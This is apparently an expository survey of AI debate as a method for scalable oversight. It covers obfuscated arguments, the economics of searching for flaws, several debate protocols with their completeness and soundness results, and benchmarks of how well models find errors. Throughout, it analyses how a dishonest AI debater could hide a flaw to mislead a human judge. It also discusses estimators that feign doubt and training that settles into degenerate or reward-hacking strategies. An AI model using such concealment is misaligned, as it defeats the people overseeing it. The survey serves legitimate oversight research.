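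### What it costs to search at random

Suppose exactly one of an argument's n steps is false, each check costs c, and exposing the false step earns R. A corrector with no idea where to look pays for k checks. Its chance of finding the flaw is k/n, so its average gain is

kR/n − kc = k(R/n − c),

which is positive only if R > nc. The number of checks makes no difference to this condition. With R = 100 and c = 1, a random search is worthwhile in an argument of 30 steps. In one of 1,024 steps, the corrector loses about 0.90 on average for every check it buys.

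A corrector that runs one check at a time and stops when it finds the flaw can break even with a smaller reward. It needs (n + 1)/2 checks on average, so it breaks even when R is about half of nc. However, it needs a budget for nearly all n checks in case it is unlucky, and this break-even figure assumes it is sure there is a flaw. If it thinks the chance of a flaw is only 50%, the break-even reward rises to about 1.5nc.

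In debate, the debater correcting an error must take part and can usually follow only one branch of the argument. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that a debater facing an obfuscated argument can do no better than guess at random. If the flaw could be in any of 1,024 places, the debater will guess wrong 1,023 times out of 1,024, so training will reward the dishonest debater nearly every time.

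Some long arguments are still easy to test. If an argument fails only when at least m of its n steps are false, a random check of a failed argument finds a false step with probability at least m/n, so the break-even reward is at most nc/m. For a million-step argument that fails only when at least 10% of its steps are false, the break-even reward is at most 10c. Barnes and Christiano therefore conclude that people can trust an argument only if a random search would expose its flaws, because it is either short or robust to a few errors. They believe that many important decisions depend on long arguments that a few errors would invalidate.

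### Which questions debate can still settle

Irving and colleagues' result for debaters with unlimited computing power covers every question in PSPACE. Barnes and Christiano's rule for questioning saved copies extends this to NEXP, a class that includes questions whose proofs may be exponentially long. When the debaters' computing power is limited to polynomial time, the class shrinks to MA. Questions in MA have proofs short enough to write out in full, which a judge can check efficiently using random choices. Debate can still save the judge time, because the opponent reads the proof and points to a bad step, but it no longer lets the judge evaluate arguments too long for the debaters to write out and search.

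*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post on the mathematics of debate, describes how this loss happens. Suppose an AI system reaches an answer in 1,000 steps, each of which would take another 1,000 steps to explain to a person, so the full explanation has a million steps. In a two-level debate, the opponent picks one of the original 1,000 steps and the system explains only that one in full, so it writes about 2,000 steps altogether. If the opponent knows that some step is false but not which, it has to check the explanations of all 1,000, and the saving disappears.

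The problem can arise even when nobody tries to hide anything. Barnes gave Filan the example of a model that trusts a rule of thumb because the rule worked throughout its training. In a debate, the model could state how well the rule worked on each half of the training data and invite its opponent to challenge either figure. Neither debater remembers the data well enough to know which figure to challenge. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident in many more answers than they could prove to that standard, step by step, to a layperson.

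### Charging debaters to pursue a branch

Barnes and Christiano also set a penalty for correction in their rules, which they call a recursion payment. After each round, both debaters say whether they would give up a small part of their score to choose which claim the next round examines. If only one is willing, that debater gives up the points and chooses the claim. If both are willing, one is picked at random, and if neither is, the debate ends.

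The payment is meant to stop dishonest debaters from stalling by returning to the same question, which could keep the debate from ever reaching a claim the judge could settle. Barnes explained to Filan that the payment also makes use of what the debaters know. A debater that knows where a real mistake is can pay several times to reach it and recover the money by winning, while one attacking a sound argument keeps paying and never finds a mistake.

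Suppose a debater pays 1 per round, reaching the final claims takes ten rounds, and winning earns 100. A debater that can locate the flaw pays 10 and gains 90 overall. A dishonest debater attacking a sound argument would pay 10 and win nothing, so it has no reason to continue. But an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument with 1,024 final claims would pay 10 for a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning 100, which is worth about 0.10, so it will not continue either. The debate ends early, and the judge has to decide between broad claims that nobody has examined closely. Guessing would be worthwhile only if the payment fell below 0.01 per round, which would do little to prevent stalling.

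### How well models find errors

The nc rule describes a corrector with no idea where to look, but most errors leave some clue. Researchers measure how well models notice such clues by giving them work with known mistakes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) assembled five datasets of this kind in *FindTheFlaws*, covering medicine, law, science, mathematics, programming and the invented language Lojban. They asked five models whether each piece of work was sound and, if not, what was wrong with it.

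One dataset contains 191 graduate-level science questions, each with a correct solution and a flawed one. Experts, most of them with doctorates, revised most of the flawed solutions to make them more likely to fool a non-expert. This dataset therefore comes closer than most to testing deliberate concealment.

| Model | Flawed solutions rejected | Flaw correctly identified | Correct solutions wrongly rejected |
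|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92% | 65% | 42% |
| o3-mini | 96% | 62% | 45% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% | 53% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 41% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 31% | 46% |

The high rejection rates overstate the models' ability to recognize flawed solutions, because the same models also rejected many correct ones. Models rejected flawed solutions more often than they identified the flaw, partly because of disagreement about where an argument first goes wrong. Even a model that could compare the correct and flawed solutions agreed with the experts only 74% of the time. The hardest test used explanations of code that reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons. The best model identified the problem in 24% of these explanations, and human programmers did so in 26%.

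Those models are now old, but newer ones have the same difficulty with hard proofs. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 proofs written by AI models, and experts marked the errors. GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of the invalid proofs but gave a sound reason for only 55%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best score for rejecting invalid proofs with a sound reason, at 56%. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% of the valid proofs but rejected only 38% of the invalid ones. Kong and colleagues deliberately kept proofs on which a checking model had given inconsistent verdicts, so models would probably do better on a more typical set.

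Models do better on errors that researchers plant in ordinary papers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve AI reviewers on 357 errors planted in 30 recent astrophysics and machine learning papers. The best reviewer found 71% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, and another found 81% in the machine learning papers. The three strongest systems found between 57% and 73% of the subtlest errors, such as a typo or a wrong sign on a minor term.

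A corrector with the means to find an error may still skip a laborious check unless the rules require it. Zubeldia and colleagues gave the coding agent Claude Code the tools to run calculations and download papers. When asked in one sentence for a referee report, it read each astrophysics paper, ran no code and found 29% of the errors. When given detailed instructions, it wrote and ran 21 programs and found 61%. But it never downloaded a cited paper, and it caught only 27% of the citation errors. A system that had to read the cited papers caught 47% of them.

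The direct cost of finding ordinary errors is already small. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and GPT-5.5 found 71 of them at about four cents each. It made 512 comments in total, about seven for every planted error it caught. Litvak did not check how many of its other comments were right, and someone would have to do so before acting on them. Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms by running AI reviewers on unaltered papers. Most systems had false-alarm rates below 10%, but 30% of their objections to the mathematics were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

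Together, all the systems in Litvak's test found 93 errors. Running the same model several times found no additional ones, so the improvement came from combining different systems. This is a drawback for self-play debate, where the corrector is a copy of the claimant and is likely to overlook the same things. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. A debater may not notice that a sentence is missing, even though it can easily point to a false one.

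These scores depend partly on the quality of the planted errors. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes a similar test across eight subjects. The best system found 72% of the errors, according to Litvak. The researchers checked 40 of their planted errors by hand and judged only 33 to be definite mistakes.

Naturally occurring errors can be harder to find. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a number theory paper that Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and a coding agent running GPT-6 Astra reviewed for 12 rounds without finding an error. OSVerify, a system in which one AI agent proposes errors and another tests them, then used an older model to find one. If each round had an independent 56% chance of catching the error, all 12 would miss it about once in 19,000 times. The rounds were therefore probably not independent, or the error was unusually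 hard to see. The case shows that a judge should not put much trust in an argument merely because similar models have repeatedly failed to fault it. It is not evidence of how often such errors occur, because Liu chose it to show the strengths of OSVerify, which he presents as one of his group's own systems.

None of these studies directly tests the problem that Barnes and Christiano described. The planted errors are mostly local mistakes that a knowledgeable reader can recognise when reading them. In the RSA-2048 example, however, the honest debater cannot tell from reading the false claim that it is false.

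### Reasons to expect fewer obfuscated arguments

There is little evidence that debaters can routinely make such arguments. Barnes told Filan that she and her colleagues had not "robustly experimentally shown" it. They had written some examples and judged from these that a practised debater could produce more. A reader who asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws was told that nobody had tested this systematically. Barnes also said that some of the mechanics arguments looked suspicious to her because they did not use simpler reasoning about energy, but that she would not have that instinct in quantum physics. An expert debater might have it, but would still have to justify it to the judge.

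Obfuscated arguments may also be hard to construct outside a few special subjects. A reader of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* pointed out that the dishonest debater has to spread its error thinly over many claims, and that in most subjects a lie on that scale would soon contradict itself. A reply distinguished weak obfuscation, which is common, from the kind in the RSA-2048 example. In the weak kind, an opponent with somewhat more time or computing power can win by finding a better answer. With RSA-2048, partial progress is almost useless because a debater has either found a factor or has not. If such all-or-nothing problems always have some recognisable structure, which nobody has yet shown, a judge could learn to distrust arguments that depend on them.

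The post also describes a way to expose a debater that claims to have solved a problem it cannot solve. The opponent chooses two large primes, multiplies them, and asks a fresh copy of the debater whether the product has factors in particular ranges. If the copy says it has none, the opponent reveals the factors. This works only when the opponent can easily create a problem with a known solution that looks just like the original. For some problems in cryptography, creating a solved example is as hard as solving one. The copy might also say it does not know, and the researchers had not found a way to make that answer count against the original debater.

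Several tests suggest that models are good at recognising a bad step when they look at it. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, found that models often write proofs containing flawed steps that they reject when shown those steps on their own. In *MathCoPilot* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rejected deliberately flawed proofs of two theorems, though this gives only four verdicts. *SnapJudge* (2026) used proofs from papers withdrawn from a machine learning conference after reviewers pointed out a flaw. GPT-5.6 Sol gave 12 of these 17 proofs a severity score of at least 5 out of 10, compared with 2 of 13 proofs that reviewers had called correct. Debate makes good use of this ability if something leads the debaters to the flawed step, but an obfuscated argument is designed to prevent that.

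The number of steps matters much less when a computer can check every one. Liu reports that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis released in November 2026 runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a formal language that software can check. Here n is enormous, but c is so small that nobody has to search at random. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means, and Liu notes that mathematicians disputed this for an earlier proof about fluid flow. Most questions that debate is meant for, such as whether a plan is safe, have no formal statement to check.

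A judge can always guard against obfuscation by rejecting every long argument that a single error could overturn, but this also rejects honest arguments of that kind. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) accepts the loss of such honest arguments, since its protocol cannot tell true arguments from false ones when they are unstable. Buhl and colleagues hoped this protocol would address what they called the main way debate training could fail. In October 2026, Li and colleagues still described the progress as limited to problems that debaters can break into sufficiently stable parts.

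## Debate protocols that make flaws cheaper to find

The rules of a debate determine who bears the burden of finding a flaw. They can make the claimant spell out more of its argument, which gives the corrector something definite to check. They can also let the corrector win without finding the flaw, but then some honest claimants lose too. Three protocols published between 2024 and 2026 divide this burden differently.

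Theorists evaluate such protocols by their completeness and soundness. A protocol is complete if an honest claimant with the right answer can win against any corrector, and sound if an honest corrector can win against any claimant with a wrong answer. A judge who believed every claimant would make debate complete but not sound, and a judge who believed none would do the opposite. The obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano described make it hard to achieve both, because the judge cannot tell them from honest arguments of the same length.

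### Making the claimant write everything out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) describes a protocol in which the claimant must write out its whole argument in steps that a person could judge. The corrector reads the argument and points to one step. The judge checks that step against the earlier ones it depends on, and the corrector wins if the step is wrong. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because both the judge and an honest debater need only limited computing power.

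The main example is an AI system that drafts a legal contract. Only a person can judge whether a passage means what it should, and paying experts to read an entire contract for every training example would cost far too much. Under the protocol, the experts read only a few sentences, however long the contract is.

The debaters do the rest of the work, and each does an amount roughly proportional to T, the number of steps in the argument. In the earlier example of an answer that takes a million steps to explain, the claimant writes all million steps instead of about 2,000, and the corrector may have to examine every one. If examining a step takes effort worth c, a volunteer would need a reward of up to 1,000,000c to make this worthwhile. The search takes no less work than before, but it can now succeed because the false step is written out and the corrector will recognise it on reaching it.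 This assumes that the corrector can accurately predict what a person would say about each step, and that the argument is short enough to write out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that very capable systems may reach conclusions for which no such argument exists.

People also disagree, so the 2024 paper includes a version for judgements that vary. Suppose the claimant is reviewing research on caffeine and learning, and leaves out one study because it estimates that 75% of people would see a clear flaw in the study's methods. If the corrector objects, the judge asks a sample of people, and the claimant wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

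The number of human judgements this version needs grows with K², where K measures how sensitive the conclusion is to people's answers. If their answers to each question shift by one percentage point, the chance of reaching a given conclusion may shift by up to K points. The method saves judgements only when K is well below the square root of T. K is small when the conclusion is an average of many answers, since a few wrong ones barely change it. K is large when the conclusion is whether the number of yes answers is odd, since a single wrong answer reverses it. Even with K = 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million human samples of the one disputed step. The theorem therefore describes how the number of judgements grows, but is no guide to how many would be needed in practice.

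When judgements are definite, the judge needs to read very little of the debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits of a debate a judge has to read. In their protocol, one debater writes down the result of every elementary operation in a computation, and the other names one operation it claims is wrong. For a computation with about a million operations, the judge reads 23 bits, of which 20 identify the disputed operation and 3 give its claimed result and two inputs. No protocol could do much better, since a judge needs at least 20 bits whenever the answer depends on a million separate inputs. But this result assumes all-powerful debaters, so it doesn't account for the work of finding the error.

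### Putting probabilities on subclaims

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* keeps the advantage of following only one branch of an argument but makes the corrector's job easier. The claimant, called the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims. The corrector, called the estimator, gives probabilities for the subclaims instead of having to say which one is false. The prover must then say where those probabilities are wrong. If neither side can find an error, the estimator wins.

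Similarly, a code reviewer who cannot find a bug in a huge, tangled function can still say that it probably contains one. The programmer then has to supply enough tests to make that doubt unreasonable.

The rules include a number ρ (rho), which sets how fragile an argument may be. With ρ = 4 and one round of subclaims, a debate goes as follows:

1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator gives the probability that the true answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no. The prover earns 1/16 if the draw matches its answer.
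2. The prover says whether the estimate was too high or too low, and lists its subclaims. The estimator gives a probability for each combination of true and false subclaims. A random draw picks one combination, which implies a yes (1) or a no (0) to the main question. A prover that said "too low" earns a quarter of this number minus the estimate, and one that said "too high" earns a quarter of the estimate minus this number. Either amount may be negative.
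3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. The judge decides whether the subclaim is true, and the prover earns or loses the full difference.

The estimator loses whatever the prover earns. The second step catches an estimator whose probabilities for the subclaims are inconsistent with its probability for the main claim.

A dishonest prover might present an argument of 100 steps, exactly one of which is false, without either side knowing which. The estimator gives the main claim a probability of zero. It treats each step as equally likely to be the false one, so it gives every step a 99% chance of being true. These estimates are consistent with each other, so the prover gains nothing in the first two stages of the debate. If the prover challenges the 99% for some step as too low in the third stage, it gains 0.01 in 99 cases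 out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, for an average of zero. Challenging it as too high also averages zero. The prover therefore gains nothing on average by hiding the flaw, and the estimator does not have to look for it.

If an honest prover has a sound 100-step proof and the estimator behaves the same way, the prover again earns nothing at first. It then says that 99% is too low, and because every step is true, it always gains 0.01. If the estimator had admitted that the claim was true, the prover would have earned 1/16, or 0.0625. The estimator therefore does better by pretending to doubt a sound proof, and the honest prover earns less than a sixth of what it should.

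In general, the protocol guarantees an honest prover an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of rounds of subclaims, provided it can answer every subclaim and its argument is stable enough. This is the completeness result. For soundness, the proof shows that for any prover there is an estimator that holds the prover's average reward to

(share of questions answered correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

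where η is a margin that the estimator can shrink by doing more computation. With ρ = 4 and d = 1, a prover that answers 60% of questions correctly earns at most 0.0375 + η, compared with 0.0625 for one that is always right. The people running the training can therefore watch the prover's average reward to see whether training has worked.

Soundness holds even when the prover's argument is unstable, so obfuscation disadvantages honest provers who have only unstable arguments. Under the protocol, the claimant loses by default when neither side can locate an error.

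### How much the estimator has to do

The researchers describe the estimator's effort as comparable to the prover's, but this holds only if each claim has few subclaims. In the general proof, the estimator has a separate probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. The bound on its work contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The estimator in the 100-step example avoids this factor only because its probabilities follow a simple pattern.

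The proof also shows that a good estimator exists, but not how to build one in practice. Its construction starts with even probabilities and corrects them whenever the prover could distinguish them from the truth. Making those corrections requires knowing the truth, so training would have to find a good estimator another way. Since the right estimates can depend on the prover's strategy, the researchers recommend training the estimator several times for each change to the prover.

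Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested whether training reaches the equilibrium. Their agents instead settled into degenerate strategies, in which the prover exploited the estimator's weaknesses or the exchange stopped carrying useful information. Guan and Hou conclude that ordinary training methods do not reliably reach an equilibrium just because the incentives there are right. Other training methods might do better, but nobody has yet shown how to produce the debaters to which the guarantee applies.

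The estimator must also know roughly what the prover knows. When the protocol came out in June 2025, a reader asked what would happen if the prover knew where the flaw was and the estimator did not. Irving replied that the theory assumes the prover and estimator are the same model or similar ones. A stronger prover could steer through its argument in ways the estimator could not defend against.

### What counts as a stable argument

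The July 2026 version of the paper defines an argument's stability by how often its conclusion changes when random errors are introduced into the true answers to its subclaims. Each answer is wrong with probability at most ε. The errors may be correlated in any way, so some may always occur together and others never. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε and every such pattern of errors, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε.

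A proof with ten necessary steps has a ρ of 10. If exactly one step is wrong and each is equally likely to be it, every step has only a 10% chance of error, yet the conclusion is certain to fail. A majority vote can be much more stable. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. At least a quarter of these favourable studies, or a sixth of all the studies, must be wrong to overturn the majority. Each favourable study must then have a 25% chance of error before the conclusion is certain to fail, so ρ is 4.

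An earlier version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities (the chance that one subclaim is true given the answers to others), which made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later joined the paper found the error and corrected it by using each subclaim's overall probability instead.

The June 2025 announcement, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), suggested getting stability from redundancy. If a claim rests on enough independent pieces of evidence, a few errors won't change the majority vote among them. But Brown-Cohen and Irving asked whether a human judge could tell if the evidence was independent.

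*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* explains why that matters. Suppose 99 pieces of evidence each have a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, a majority will almost never be wrong together. But if all 99 depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being wrong, they will all be wrong together 10% of the time. A majority vote among them can then be stable in the formal sense and still be wrong. Checking a single piece can't distinguish the two cases, because its error rate is 10% in both. The objection applies to creating reliability by adding evidence, not to the corrected definition, which already allows for errors that occur together.

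### Does this solve the obfuscation problem?

Barnes praised the technical work in a comment on the announcement, but she found the paper's title a little misleading and did not think the result should be a "substantial update" on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Jacob Pfau, who worked on the safety case based on debate, asked why. He thought most people had not realised that obfuscation need only be a problem for completeness, and that the result should change their minds significantly. Barnes answered that she had always seen it that way. She said the original problem was to tell a certain kind of honest argument from a dishonest one, which a protocol that rejects both does not do. She did not think the new protocol solved the examples in her and Christiano's post.

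Irving agreed with Barnes's original comment and added that most later experiments on scalable oversight had been too weak to detect the problem. Barnes wanted new experiments to use well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and to test whether those judges reach the right answer very reliably, not just whether they beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

The two sides disagree mainly about what people believed beforehand. Both accept that the protocol protects the judge by rejecting some honest arguments, so its value depends on how many important questions have a stable argument, which nobody has measured. Barnes would prefer a protocol that accepts a long, fragile argument when the debaters could quickly tell which branch contained a flaw. Mathematicians can do this with many lemmas but not with the factors of a huge number.

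Barnes also said that the stability condition, as originally defined, ruled out any argument in which errors accumulate, including any proof that needs every step to be correct. The corrected definition lets the chance of error grow by a factor of ρ at each level, so it allows a proof with four necessary steps when ρ is 4. Longer proofs need a larger ρ, which makes the search more work, until it takes as much work as checking everything.

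### Sampling a subclaim instead of searching for the false one

Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol in October 2026 that covers the same class of problems. The claimant divides its claim into subclaims and says which are true. The corrector can then object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. If the objection is correct, the claimant loses at once. Otherwise, the corrector picks a subclaim at random, and the debate continues with that subclaim. After a set number of rounds, the judge checks the remaining claim.

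Suppose the question is whether most of the 99 papers on a topic support a certain modelling assumption, and the claimant lists 66 that it says do. If in fact most do not, at most 49 papers support the assumption, so at least 17 of the 66 entries are false. Without knowing anything about the papers, the corrector can pick one entry at random and have at least a 17/66 chance, or roughly 1/4, of finding a false one.

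If the claimant instead says that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, a single false entry would reverse the conclusion. The corrector would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. It wins without doing so, by pointing out that one error would change the result.

| Papers said to support the claim | Fewest false entries if the conclusion is false | Chance that one random check finds one | Sensitivity ρ |
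|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 60 | 11 | 18% | 5.5 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

The last column gives the argument's fractional block sensitivity, a measure from the theory of how many questions an algorithm must ask. Each subclaim gets a weight, and every set of errors that would reverse the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of the weights. With 66 supporting papers, it takes 17 errors to reverse the conclusion, so each paper gets a weight of 1/17 and the sum is 66/17, or about 3.9. In a proof with 99 necessary steps, each step gets a weight of 1 and the sum is 99.

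The corrector can also use the weights to sample subclaims. If it picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, it has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one whenever the conclusion is false. When the claimant's answers to the subclaims are correct, this ρ equals the ρ in the corrected definition of stability. A designer who sets the limit at 4 will therefore accept a claim of 66 supporting papers but not one of 65.

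The rule can defeat an honest claimant even when nobody lies. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, the correct answer is yes, but a claimant who relies on the vote will lose. To win, the claimant needs a less sensitive argument, which may not exist.

### What repeated sampling costs

Deciding whether one of the 99 papers is correct may itself require a debate. Suppose there are three levels, each with 99 subclaims and a sensitivity of at most 4. A false claim at one level leads to a false claim at the next with a probability of at least 1/4, so a lie at the top survives until the judge's check with a probability of at least

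1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/64.

A full search would have to examine 99³ = 970,299 final claims, compared with 4³ = 64 for random sampling. If the corrector pays c for each run and earns R for exposing the lie, it breaks even at R = 64c.

One run will usually miss the lie, so the debate has to be repeated. The chance of missing it N times in a row is at most (63/64)^N. To catch it with 95% probability, N must satisfy

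(63/64)^N ≤ 0.05,

which gives N ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(63/64) = 190.2. The corrector therefore needs about 190 runs, or 191 to be strictly above 95%. In each run the claimant lists up to 297 subclaims and the judge checks one final claim. Altogether the claimant writes at most about 57,000 subclaims, many of them repeats, because every run starts from the same top-level claim.

| Protocol, for an argument with three levels of 99 subclaims | Claimant's work | Corrector's work | Judge's work |
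|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | Writes out all 970,299 final claims | Checks them until it finds a false one | Checks 1 |
| Sensitivity-based debate, with ρ = 4 | Writes up to 297 subclaims per run | Measures the sensitivity and samples at random | Checks 1 per run, or about 190 in all |

Random sampling reduces the amount of searching because the argument contains redundancy, and the claimant has to supply that redundancy. If the argument had three levels of 99 necessary steps, the sensitivity would be 99 at each level, and random sampling would be no better than searching everything.

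These figures also assume that the judge never makes a mistake, in which case an honest claimant wins every run and a single loss proves the claimant wrong. But if the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true final claims, an honest claimant has an 85% chance of losing at least one of 191 runs. The designers would then have to compare failure rates, which takes more runs.

Li and colleagues improve on prover-estimator debate in two ways. Their guarantee holds for each individual question, whereas the earlier one holds only on average over many questions. Honest play is also a dominant strategy, meaning each honest debater can follow one fixed plan whatever its opponent does. Li and colleagues argue that this makes training more stable and tractable, which would help with the failures that Guan and Hou observed. Their paper is theoretical, so this remains a prediction.

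### Why no protocol can do much better without more information

Li and colleagues also prove that the number of checks their protocol makes is close to the minimum. If an argument has d levels, each with a sensitivity of at least ρ, then however a checker chooses its m checks, someone can place the errors so that the conclusion is false but the checks hit an error with a probability of at most m/ρ^d. To be wrong no more than 5% of the time, a checker therefore needs at least 0.9ρ^d checks. For ρ = 4 and d = 3, that is at least 58 checks, while the protocol makes about 190.

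This limit holds even if an honest corrector helps the judge, both can see the entire argument, and they choose each check based on earlier results. It assumes that the final claims are all different questions and, most importantly, that human judgement is a black box. The checker can learn what a person thinks about a question only by asking that question (or by having a model predict the answer), and no answer gives information about the others.

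Unlike the black boxes in the theorem, real judgements offer clues to where the errors are. A person who finds one careless calculation in a paper will look harder at the rest, and the models that reviewed flawed proofs and papers often found errors far more reliably than random sampling would. A corrector that notices such clues can do better than the theorem's limit. An obfuscated argument removes the clues, so the limit applies again. Li and colleagues think further progress in theory will require relaxing the black-box assumption, although they doubt that anyone could examine human judgement the way a mathematician examines a computer program.

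In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) show how extra structure can help in protocols with a single AI system, a judge and no opponent. If the answers the system relies on follow a low-degree polynomial, a type of formula in which the values at different points constrain one another, the judge needs to look up only one of them. A database, and even the contents of the web, can be put into this form, but nobody knows how to do this for human judgement.

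For human judgement, Chen and colleagues rely on stability instead. If a conclusion stays the same when up to 1% of the answers behind it are wrong, the judge only needs to check on the order of 100 answers, however many there are in total, and can do so without a corrector. They see this as an advantage because debate works only if the second model has equal ability and a reason to be truthful. They suggest making more questions stable by rewording them or by asking several people and taking the majority answer, though a majority helps less if those people tend to make the same mistakes. Both sides must also agree on the exact computation in advance, whereas debaters can work out their subclaims as they go.

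A proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan shows that no such protocol can work for every computation. When an argument is fragile, meaning its conclusion depends on every answer being right, a judge without an opposing debater has to check every answer. An opponent is therefore most valuable in this case, provided it can recognise the false step. For stable arguments, spot checks may replace much of what an opponent does, without anyone having to reward corrections.

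### When a computer can check every step

A formal proof is as fragile as an argument can be, since one invalid step ruins it. Liu's example, the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis from November 2026, has about 17 million lines, which software checks. If a person had to judge each line instead, and each were a necessary step, the sensitivity would be 17 million and no sampling scheme would help. With software, if checking one line costs a millionth of a dollar, for example, checking all of them costs $17. A sceptic can rerun the check, so nobody has to offer a reward for finding a flaw.

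Machine checking also helps with the theory of debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote a Lean version of their theorem about varying human judgements. Some of its constants differ from the paper's, and they advise readers who are unsure to trust the Lean version. In the paper on prover-estimator debate, the researchers credit Lean with rejecting Irving's incomplete understanding of earlier versions of the proof. But the mistaken definition of stability got into a preprint, and people found it. A proof checker can catch a bad step only in the parts of an argument that someone has written in its language.

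*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests requiring debaters to supply Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and using prover-estimator debate for the rest. In a review of drug trials, for instance, software could check the statistical calculations, but people would still have to judge whether each trial was well run. This division would work best if every argument that relied on human judgement were stable.

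Many arguments are neither formally checkable nor stable. No formal language can establish whether a contract expresses what the parties wanted or whether a study has a serious methodological flaw. In some of these cases, one small error can also defeat the whole argument. Companies and governments have lost millions of dollars because of misplaced commas in contracts and laws, so an argument that a contract is sound may depend on every passage being right. Lean cannot check such an argument, and both protocols that require stability would reject it. Doubly-efficient debate can handle it if people give definite answers about each passage, but the corrector has to read the whole contract.

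## Convincing a judge who can err

A corrector who reads a whole contract and finds a misplaced comma still has to convince the judge that it matters. Most guarantees for debate protocols assume that the judge rules correctly on the debate's final claim. Real judges make mistakes, so a corrector can lose despite being right.

Suppose a corrector already knows that an answer is wrong. Let e be the chance that it can state the flaw correctly, and a the chance that the judge accepts a correct explanation. If the judge dismisses every vague or mistaken objection, the corrector's chance of winning is

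p = e × a.

If e is 0.7 and a is 0.6, p is 0.42, which is below the threshold of 0.47 in the original example. This value of e is close to the best model's rate on science questions in Recchia and colleagues' test.

### Detecting an error without being able to explain it

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) measured the gap between detecting errors and explaining them. The researchers trained language models to answer questions, predict whether an answer contained a flaw, and write critiques. Each model wrote two answers to the same question. The researchers first chose between them using the model's prediction of which was more likely to be flawed, then chose again using its critiques, after people had judged whether each critique was valid and how serious a problem it raised. If the predictions lead to better choices than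 the critiques do, the model is detecting problems that it does not put into words.

This happened with summaries of stories and articles, and with logic puzzles. With addition and multiple-choice reading questions, the critiques led to better choices of answers. On summaries, the gap between detecting errors and explaining them was about the same for small and large models.

Hidden knowledge of flaws may not explain the whole gap. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model might recognise the writing style of a person who often makes mistakes, and mark the summary down without noticing any particular error. The critiques also had an advantage because a person checked each one before it counted.

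Even so, the critiques helped people find flaws that someone had deliberately hidden in a summary. People found 27% of these flaws on their own and 45% with eight critiques from a model. The share of their objections that were valid hardly changed.

Those models had learned by imitating critiques that people wrote. Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4. Contractors planted subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, described each bug, and ranked several critiques of the altered code. A second model learned to predict these rankings, and CriticGPT was trained to write critiques that this model scored highly.

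Reviewers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of paid programmers in 63% of cases when the bugs occurred naturally, and in more than 80% when contractors had planted them. The programmers typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. McAleese and colleagues estimated that achieving the same improvement in catching planted bugs only by using a larger model would take about 30 times as much pretraining compute.

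CriticGPT still reported bugs that did not exist and made trivial complaints. Its longer critiques identified more real bugs but also more false ones. Programmers working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

The contractors who ranked the critiques could see a description of the planted bug. CriticGPT therefore learned to write explanations that a well-informed reader would recognise as correct, which is easier than convincing someone who does not know where the bug is. Kong and colleagues tested newer models on mathematical proofs and found that the gap between detecting an error and explaining it persists.

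### Explaining an error without convincing the judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested persuasion separately from detection. They trained a critic on solutions to competition-style maths problems. When they rewarded it for correctly saying whether a solution's final answer was right, it learned to do this reasonably well. It improved slowly in a second version, where it earned a reward only if a weaker model, acting as judge, reached the correct verdict after reading its comments.

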